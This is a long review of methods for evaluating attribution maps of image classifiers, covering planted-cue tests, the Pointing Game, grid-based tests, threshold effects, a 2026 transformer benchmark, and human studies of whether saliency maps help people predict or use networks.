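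They used SSIM to compare each method's maps with two versions of the right answer. One gives equal weight to the whole background and none to the animal. The other weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. These are some of the results, averaged over 190 images:

| Method | Equal weights | Weights from the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
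| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, preset mixture of rules | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The two methods that rank lowest in the first column rank highest in the second. Equal weights penalise a map that concentrates on a few bamboo stems, even if the network uses those stems. The second column mostly measures whether a method treats the background the same way with and without the animal, so an edge detector could do well on it. The differences among the other methods are modest, with standard errors of up to 0.04 in the first column.

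Guided Backpropagation and the LRP mixture came close to the plain gradient here, although the same paper found that neither depends on the upper layers of VGG-16. The test needs a control network that has not learned the shortcut, because a method that highlights the bamboo might do so for any network.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added one. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. Three comparisons then tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation:

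| Network and image | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, image with the cue | Does the map highlight the cue? | Yes for tags and stripes, less so for blur |
| Normal and spurious networks, image with the cue | Do their maps look alike? | The methods are prone to false alarms |
| Normal and spurious networks, image without the cue | Do their maps differ? | Not enough to reveal the shortcut |

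The false alarms are the most serious result for anyone who uses maps to audit a model, because a highlighted tag may lead them to conclude wrongly that the network relies on it. One likely cause is that Guided Backpropagation and multiplication by the pixel values both tend to bring out sharp edges and high contrast, which tags have. The third finding is less of a criticism, because no map can highlight a tag that is not in the image. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with it. A more direct test is to add the cue to other images and count how many predictions change, as they did to sort their networks.

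*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also used planted cues and found that a squared and smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did better than the ordinary one. But squared SmoothGrad came last in the bird-and-dog test when scored against the equal-weight answer, so the benefit of squaring appears to depend on how a test defines the right answer. Bastings and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that, for text, the best method varied with the task and the planted cue.

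For language models, grammar can supply the known answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* provides a dataset of real sentences for comparing LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, another decomposition method. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because "keys" is plural, so the attribution for "are" rather than "is" should fall mainly on "keys". Using real sentences avoids artificial text, but the test assumes that the model follows the grammatical rule. If the model relies on another plural word nearby, a faithful map will highlight that word and score lower as a result. Replacing "keys" with "key" and checking that the model switches to "is" would show which sentences are safe to use.

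## Judging maps by eye and by overlap with the object

Ordinary photographs don't come with a known correct attribution map, so researchers often judge a map by eye or by how well it overlaps with the labelled object. The result depends on both the attribution method and how a program turns its scores into a picture.

### Display choices

Smilkov and colleagues call the mapping from scores to colours "surprisingly nuanced". The table shows the same four scores displayed in several ways, where 0 is black and 1 is the brightest colour. For the last row, the pixel values in the photograph are 0, 0.4, 1 and 0.5.

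| Display | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | −3 | 1 | 40 |
| Absolute values, scaled to the maximum | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Absolute values, capped at 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Positive scores only, capped at 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Capped absolute values × image, rescaled | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

When one pixel scores far above the rest, a heatmap without a cap shows a single bright dot. A cap makes the other pixels visible but hides how far that pixel exceeds it, even when its score is ten times the cap. On a 224 × 224 image, a cap at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same full brightness. Taking absolute values makes pixels that count against the class look like support for it. Multiplying the scores by the image removes black pixels and brightens white ones relative to the rest.

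A red and blue colour scale should have its neutral colour at zero. If a program stretches the scale from the lowest score to the highest, here from −3 to 40, the neutral colour falls at 18.5 and A appears blue although it supports the class. Stretching also hides the size of the scores, because a nearly flat map with scores between 0.50 and 0.51 gets as much contrast as one with scores between 0 and 1.

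These choices can make similar scores from two methods look different. A fair comparison uses the same settings for every method, and the caption should list them.

### SmoothGrad's visual comparison

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation by eye. They looked for visual coherence, meaning that a map highlights the object and not the background, and for class discrimination, meaning that in a photograph of two objects, the map for each class concentrates on the matching object.

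"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compared maps for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. To test class discrimination, the paper used images with at least two recognisable objects, scaled the maps for two classes to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and displayed the difference in red and blue. SmoothGrad separated the classes best and guided backpropagation worst.

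The random sample reduces the risk of cherry-picking, but the people who proposed SmoothGrad judged the maps themselves, and they report no ratings or independent assessors. The result on guided backpropagation is the most credible because both the theory and the randomisation tests support it.

Visual coherence is also a questionable goal, because it assumes that the network uses the object. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a correct map would highlight the snow, which would look incoherent. An edge detector's output would trace the wolf and look convincing. Someone who expects the network to use the animal would then trust that output over the map that reveals the fault.

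Visual inspection is safer for problems that people can recognise without knowing where the evidence is, such as a map that stays the same when the user selects another class, or one that shows the borders of a transformer's patches.

### The Pointing Game

The Pointing Game replaces visual judgement with a score, the proportion of images in which the method's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region an annotator marked. The energy-based version uses the whole map and measures the share of the attribution that lies inside the object, similar to relevance mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI.

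The hit-or-miss score and the energy score can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a map has a total attribution of 100, of which 10 falls on the object, including the brightest pixel. It scores a hit, but its energy score is only 0.10. A second map with the same total might have 80 on the object and its brightest pixel just outside, which gives a miss and an energy score of 0.80.

Chance levels rise with the size of the marked region. If the region covers 60% of the image, a random pixel falls inside it 60% of the time, and a uniform map has an energy score of 0.60. Annotators often mark a rectangular box, which can be much larger than the object, so a Pointing Game score is hard to interpret without the chance level.

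### Grids with regions that cannot matter

Both versions of the game assume that the evidence lies on the object. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) weaken this assumption by controlling which parts of the input can affect the output.

The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG) joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. The network must have classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. A method's score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell of the class being explained, so a uniform map scores 0.25. However, if two cells contain different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the logit for the first breed. A faithful map would then highlight both dogs and get a lower score.

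Their own test, DiFull, disconnects the cells by processing each photograph separately and giving each cell its own copy of the final classifier. Nothing outside a cell can influence that cell's logits, so any attribution there must be wrong. One class also appears in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that mark anything resembling the class. DiPart, a less artificial version, lets neighbouring cells have a little influence near the borders, and it gave similar results.

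The 2022 study used two convolutional networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks and added LRP. Both studies computed 2,000 maps per method for each test and applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG at the last layer | DiFull |
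|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Close to chance | Similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| LRP, with z-plus in most convolutional layers | Strong | Strong | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Strong | Marks both copies of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | Inconsistent | Much better | Good |
| RISE (scores from random masks) | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM's usual advantage over Integrated Gradients in localisation therefore comes largely from the layer at which it is applied. At the last layer, the activations already separate the objects, and a method has to explain only the final step of the computation. However, the resulting map leaves most of the network unexplained.

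Grad-CAM fails DiFull because it gives each feature map a single weight and so highlights both copies of the class. As in the earlier two-map example, this is an error only when the network treats positions differently.

Passing DiFull is weak evidence that an attribution method is good. The gradient outside the cell is exactly zero, so gradient × input would pass even if its scores inside the cell were noise. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good score necessary but not sufficient.

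LRP's strong results on GridPG depend on the propagation rule. With the γ-rule in the convolutional layers, localisation was poor for γ up to 0.01 and good for larger values. Rao and colleagues suggest that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs of the last layer's scores down to the pixels. GridPG counts only positive attribution, so the input map scores well as long as the last layer's positive scores fall in the right places. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that, under such rules, the last layers mostly brighten or dim areas of a fixed pattern.

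### Spatial smoothing

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring a finished map can greatly improve its GridPG score. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell have scores of 5 and −4, and those in another cell have 5 and −6. Each cell has half of the positive attribution, so the map scores 0.5. Averaging within each cell gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the correct cell now has all the positive attribution and the map scores 1. In a network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up to the output, so sums over nearby pixels are more meaningful than the scores of single pixels.

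On VGG11, Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input and blurred with a wide filter scored better than Grad-CAM maps at the last layer. With blurring, the two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 without blur to 0.80 with a filter 129 pixels wide, then fell to 0.71 at 257 pixels. On ResNet-18, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.63.

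For gradient × input, blurring helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero, making the signs of the contributions nearly arbitrary. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 removed the benefit. Where blurring worked, it beat SmoothGrad run with 15 noisy copies at the best of several noise levels, and it required no extra runs of the network.

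The test favors blurred maps because each cell is 224 pixels wide and a method gets no credit for finding the right part of an animal. But the blur spread some attribution across the cell borders, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores. Spatial smoothing is a reasonable way to find the region that supports a class, but not to decide whether the network used an ear or an eye.

### Showing the best and worst cases

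A few example maps can make almost any method look good. Rao and colleagues instead sort all of a method's maps by their localisation score and divide them at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles. They average the maps in each group and show the median example beside the average. Averaging works because the correct cell is in the same place in every map.

On DiFull, this display showed that RISE located the right cell for about half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the rest, which a single average score would hide. On GridPG, the worst maps from Grad-CAM and gradient × input at the last layer often highlighted features in other cells that fit the target class, and the network may have used those features. The lowest group is therefore worth checking closely, because it can reveal faults in the network as well as in the method.

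### Where to cut the map

Another common measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the object's region with the part of the map above a threshold. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) tested how the threshold affects the ranking of methods. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 to recognise melanoma, scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and compared seven methods on 500 skin images. The last column gives the area under the curve of IoU plotted against the threshold.

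| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (Integrated Gradients summed over image regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
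| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, while plain Integrated Gradients always ranks last. Aksoy says the threshold alters rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that figure is a change in one method's IoU relative to its own area score.

Using the area avoids choosing one threshold, but the area still weights every threshold equally and depends on the scaling. A single extreme pixel pushes the rest of a map below most thresholds, so capping outliers could change the results. The area covers only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, a range of 0.9, so LIME's area is exactly 10% below its constant IoU.

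Some of the differences come from the set-up. The study computed Grad-CAM at an earlier layer than usual, where it tends to localise less well. Grad-CAM's area score rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, but even a poor map overlaps more with a large lesion. On small lesions, XRAI scored only slightly higher than Blur IG (0.106 against 0.096).

### The August 2026 benchmark

Most of these comparisons used convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the results also hold for transformers. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks: ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values, and MaxViT-S alternates between local and image-wide attention. MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolution, and EfficientViT-B1 and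 B2 replace the softmax with a linear operation that needs less computation.

The benchmark reportedly uses the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, and its maps explain the predicted class. Each photograph has an exact outline of the object. The Pointing Game uses the box around that outline, and the energy score uses the outline itself. Each cell below gives the Pointing Game score, then the energy score.

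| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.93, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.92, 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97, 0.46 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.38 | 0.92, 0.45 |
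| Plain gradient | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.58, 0.28 | 0.66, 0.38 |

A random point scores 0.61 in the Pointing Game because the boxes are large, and a random map has an energy score of 0.18. Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score is near-perfect on ResNet-50 but about chance on EfficientViT-B2. Its perfect scores on other networks overstate how well it localizes the object, since only about half of its attribution on Swin-B lies on the object. VarGrad's energy score equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

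No energy score exceeds 0.60, but the benchmark computed them for only six methods, all gradient-based or class activation maps. A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because the network may use the background, and Grad-CAM's enlarged 7 × 7 grid cannot follow an outline. The benchmark also takes absolute values before scoring, so evidence against the class counts as attribution. The energy score and the Pointing Game can also disagree about whether a method fails. Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 is below chance in the Pointing Game, but its energy score is more than twice the chance level.

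When the methods were ranked by Pointing Game score on each network, the correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so tiny differences decided their order. The large drops are better evidence that results on convolutional networks do not transfer. Averaged over the eight networks, SmoothGrad had the best Pointing Game rank, significantly ahead of the plain gradient and gradient × input.

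### Stability and the null result

The benchmark also measured max-sensitivity, which is how much a map changes under small changes to the image. Lower values mean a more stable map.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.4 | 73.5 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.2 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

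A few images account for the extreme averages. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 with 100 images, the average was 18.1, but the median was only 2.0 and the worst image reached 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. In the same rerun, a different implementation lowered Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27, so a standard method's stability can depend on the code.

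Nishankar and colleagues blame the Grad-CAM++ denominator, which can approach zero when attention links every position to every other. A simpler possible cause is that transformer activations can be negative. The usual coefficient is 1/(2 + g·S), where g is a gradient and S is the sum of activations. After a ReLU, S is never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 for the positive gradients that the method keeps. If S is negative, the denominator can fall toward zero.

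Stability alone doesn't make a map good, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. Attention Rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, 0.09, but its map was nearly flat and located objects hardly better than a random point.

Faithfulness correlation, which compares scores with the effect of removing random sets of features, did not separate the methods. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and the statistical test showed no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). The settings may explain this result, because each trial altered only 224 of the 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%), and scattered changes of that size may barely affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

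### Limits of the benchmark

The networks differ in size as well as design, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot show that the type of attention accounts for the size of a drop. It uses one random seed, and with only eight networks its tests can detect only large differences between methods. Attention Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. The benchmark has no separate results for small objects or particular classes.

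The number of images is also in doubt. Nearly all the Pointing Game scores also appear in the HiLRP paper, where Nishankar and colleagues report using 100 images for the full comparison. The scores also suggest a small sample, because all 33 published for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths. That would happen with 50 images, whereas 1,000 images should give odd hundredths about half the time. With 100 images, Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 would have a standard error of 0.05, so it would not be clearly below the chance level of 0.61, though the drop from 0.98 would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

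### EfficientViT and the central blob

The two papers share a first author but explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. The HiLRP paper attributes it to linear attention, which it says leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 × 7 map, the same size as in Swin and PVT-v2, and attributed the failure to its flatness. Over 20 images, activation strength varied about half as much between positions in EfficientViT as in Swin (coefficients of variation of 0.29 and 0.56).

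The direct check rules out the missing map as the cause, but flat feature maps are still only a plausible cause. Grad-CAM's maps on EfficientViT were sharply concentrated in the wrong places, not flat. Flat feature maps could produce this if they nearly cancel when weighted and summed, and rescaling then magnifies what remains, but neither paper tests this.

In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues also scored a control map, a fixed blob at the centre of every image that uses neither the image nor the network. Because the objects in this dataset are large and central, the blob reached the ceiling of the Pointing Game. It also beat every attribution method on IoU and on average precision, another measure of overlap. A Pointing Game score near 1 on such photographs is therefore no evidence that a map reflects the network. A central blob does much worse on the 2 × 2 grids, where it puts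 a quarter of its attribution in each cell and scores 0.25, the same as a uniform map.

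## Testing whether maps help people

Some researchers have shown maps to people to test directly whether the maps are useful, something that a map's overlap with the object doesn't measure. Their studies measure three things: which map people prefer, whether maps help them predict what a network will do, and whether maps help them with a task of their own, such as finding a fracture in an X-ray.

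A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of attribution maps for images. She notes that maps often raised people's trust in a network without improving the decisions they made with its help.

### What a sound study needs

To measure a benefit, a study needs a control group that does the same task without maps. If the network's answer appears beside the map, the control group must see the answer too. Otherwise, any benefit could come from the answer rather than the map. Müller excluded several experiments on finding targets in images for this reason.

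A study also needs cases where the network is wrong. Suppose that a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and people must accept or reject each of its answers:

| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| With maps | 78 | 4 | 82 |

Here the maps make people more willing to agree with the network, whether or not it is right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but people catch 4 errors instead of 10. A study that used only the first 80 images would show accuracy improving from 90% to 97.5%.

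### Preferences and ratings

Preference is the easiest of the three to measure. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, collected ratings of maps from networks trained to have smoother gradients, using adversarial training and a smoothing block. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. The smoothing block, near the start of the network, blurs each feature map, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps.

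A calculation for a single layer motivates this design. If f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function, the plain gradient map is H′(w·x)·w. When the input moves from x to x′, the map changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Lower curvature and smaller weights therefore make the map steadier. The smoothing block is meant to have a similar effect in a deep network, but the calculation does not prove that it does.

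In the human study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated plain gradient maps from three networks on a scale from 1 to 5. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table lists the ratings with each network's accuracy and its maps' scores on ROAD, the removal test without retraining, where higher is better.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
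|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information" rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ROAD score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students gave the most accurate network the lowest trust ratings. That network is much easier to fool with deliberate changes to the image, which is a reason to distrust it, but the students could not have learned this from a heatmap. Their comments suggest they were judging the maps' appearance, since they often called the maps from ordinary training too noisy. The ROAD scores differed much less than the ratings did. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* presents the ratings as support for its training method,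 but no participant had to predict an output or catch an error.

*AIM* (2025) reports a similar preference for maps from its own network. Participants saw two Grad-CAM maps of the same image, one from that network and one from an ordinary ConvNeXt, and chose the new network's map in 70.7% of evaluations. Since the maps explain different networks, both could be accurate.

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven existing methods on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Thirty-three participants marked the part of a painting that they thought relevant to a word, such as "snake", and then ranked the seven methods' maps by how well they matched the marked area. CLIP Surgery and LeGrad, which are adapted to networks like CLIP, ranked near the top with Score-CAM, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM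 ranked near the bottom. CLIP Surgery and LeGrad had also done best when Schneider measured overlap with labelled objects in nearly 2,000 artworks.

The two results probably agree because a map does better in both when it covers the area that a person would mark. People can mark the wrong area. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that made the same mistake would have matched their markings better than a correct one. Participants agreed much less about abstract words. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet painting and 0.71 for a snake, but low for "lustful".

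### Recognising which class a map explains

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two human studies when they introduced Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 online workers saw maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and named the kind that each map showed. The workers gave nine answers for each map, and there were 90 maps per method.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% |
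| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing between two objects would give 50% accuracy. People did no better than that with Guided Backpropagation, as expected from maps that hardly change with the class. They did better with Guided Grad-CAM, but still misread almost four maps in ten. The task is also a poor test of whether people understood the network, because a program that ignored the network and outlined the named object would have scored very well.

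The second study compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each network and rated which network was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16's average advantage was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps can help people place trust in the network that generalises better.

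The study compared only one pair of networks, so the workers may have preferred the network with the better-looking maps, which happened to be the more accurate one. The graduate students' ratings show that this preference can also lead people to favour less accurate networks. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps depend little on the network's decision, already gave most of the advantage. Because both networks were right about every image, the study could not test whether maps help people notice mistakes.

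Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, ran a larger study of the same kind, using networks that connect images with text. On these networks, a map for "cat" may highlight a dog. The network represents each word by a vector of length 1, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the vectors for A and B, and the map depends linearly on the vector, then

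map for B = cos θ · (map for A) + remainder.

Bilgiç and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two ImageNet classes averaged 0.59 over all pairs, so a map for an absent object can contain much of the map for a present one. Before computing the map, their method removes the part of a word's vector that is shared with a list of other words.

They recruited 200 participants and made 1,500 heatmaps from 50 photographs, using five attribution methods with and without this correction. Participants said whether each heatmap showed one of two objects in the photograph or neither, and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the heatmap conveyed it. The correction improved accuracy and both ratings.

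However, the test favoured the correction, because the list of other words for each photograph contained only its two objects and one absent object. The method had therefore removed what the word shared with the main alternatives participants were choosing between. A user who doesn't know which alternatives matter may benefit less. The second rating also depends on the first task, because someone who has just answered wrongly has a reason to rate the heatmap lower. As in the first Grad-CAM study, the correct answer was the word the researchers had selected rather than the network's decision.

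*MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a method for highlighting image regions, describes a useful way to measure performance separately from preference. Participants first classify an image using a single heatmap and the parts of the image it selects. They see the whole image, its correct label and the maps from all four methods side by side only after they have answered. Every method reveals the same amount of the image, so none has the advantage of showing more.

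### Predicting the network

Predicting a network's output on a new image is a harder test, because people have to learn something general from the maps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided 64 participants into four groups, which saw only maps, only the network's class scores, both, or neither. The maps came from LRP's α-β rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and the network was a VGG16.

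Participants had to predict whether the network would detect a particular animal in each of 14 new photographs. The animal was a cat for half of the photographs and a horse for the other half. To help them, the researchers showed 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false detections. Only these examples had maps. Participants earned a bonus for every correct prediction.

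People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over 14 photographs. The class scores had no significant effect, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people were.

Both groups did worse than they would have by always predicting that the network would detect the animal. The network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, six correctly and four wrongly, so this strategy would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know these proportions, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network.

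Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about these categories, partly because it included no photographs in which the network had correctly found no animal. They add that a map of a missed animal usually highlights very little, so it cannot show what was lacking.

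The maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. The rest were general properties such as colour, background or image quality. If poor lighting causes an error, a map may direct attention away from the cause.

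Kim and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could tell from a map if a network relied more on the content of an image or on a caption written in it. Participants answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A map can highlight both the object and the caption, and then the viewer has to judge their relative importance from the colours.

Other studies found clearer benefits. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people always had to predict the network's answer, but needed different knowledge to do so:

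| What people had to work out | Effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Whether the network relied on a misleading cue | Helped |
| How it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf | Helped |
| Why it confused two similar species of fox | No help |

Maps can help in the first two cases because people mostly need to know where the evidence is. With the foxes, the maps probably looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong. Colin and colleagues also tested highlights computed without the network, from the image alone. People made worse predictions with these highlights than with no map, so the benefit of real maps did not come merely from drawing attention to part of the image.

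Of the uses covered in Müller's review, finding misleading cues has the most consistent support, though maps give only limited help. In studies by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), maps made people less willing to recommend a biased network for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one, but people did not reject the biased network completely. When the fault was mislabelled training data or reset weights, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the network by its predicted labels. In another study, Grad-CAM helped people report that a network relied on an artefact, while people shown Integrated Gradients maps did no better than chance.

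Professional developers told interviewers that they used maps to form and test ideas about what a network was doing. Some stopped looking for faults after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. A map can suggest where to look for a fault, but the developer still has to check how many images the fault affects.

### Helping people with their own task

The evidence is weaker when people classify the images themselves with the network's help. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked people whether everyday objects matched a given label. According to Müller, maps did not improve people's accuracy, and AI experts benefited no more than laypeople. Real maps were also no more useful than highlights computed from the image alone.

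Maps also did not help people overall in distinguishing dog breeds, a harder task where the network should be more useful. On images altered to fool the network, maps made people less accurate. Müller suggests that people who did not know the breeds were more easily led to accept a wrong answer. Similar examples from the dataset were more useful than maps in this study.

HIVE, a 2022 study by another group led by a researcher named Kim, found that people performed better than chance. Participants chose between four possible classes for an image, each with its own map. The researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "class 1", so participants could rely only on the maps. This result shows that the maps contained some usable information, but not that people would do better with them than with just the photograph and a class name. Participants also tended to accept wrong predictions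 when they saw maps, a problem that studies limited to correct predictions cannot detect.

Specialists did not usually benefit either. In Müller's review, maps mostly failed to improve doctors' classification of medical images compared with no explanation, and they did not help sonar experts identify mines. In one medical study (Sayres et al., 2019), maps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. The overall effect of such maps depends on how common the disease is, so a study with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients could misrepresent their value in screening.

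Maps were more useful for teaching. In two studies, learners who were shown maps as feedback while practising telling similar categories apart later did better on a test. In these tasks, the network already uses the small detail that separates the categories, which the learner has yet to learn. Experienced chess players also chose better moves with one kind of map, but two other kinds made their play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions on the board.

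### The overall pattern

Of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed, 47 compared a condition with maps to one without. Of these 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions. They do not measure the size or reliability of the effects. The review did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of performance.

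Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the task. When people judged the network, maps tended to help most when it was wrong, especially if it had used the wrong part of the image, because people checking a network look for suspicious evidence. When people classified the images themselves, maps helped only when the network was right, because someone who relies on a map to find the answer will also follow it to a wrong one.

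The attribution method mattered less than Müller expected, though the evidence is mixed. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a map, 18 found differences in performance, 9 found none, and 11 did not compare them. The differences were most prominent when people had to recognise an object from the few pieces of the image the method selected. Performance on this task depends heavily on which pieces are shown, but the task has little in common with ordinary use, where people see the whole image.

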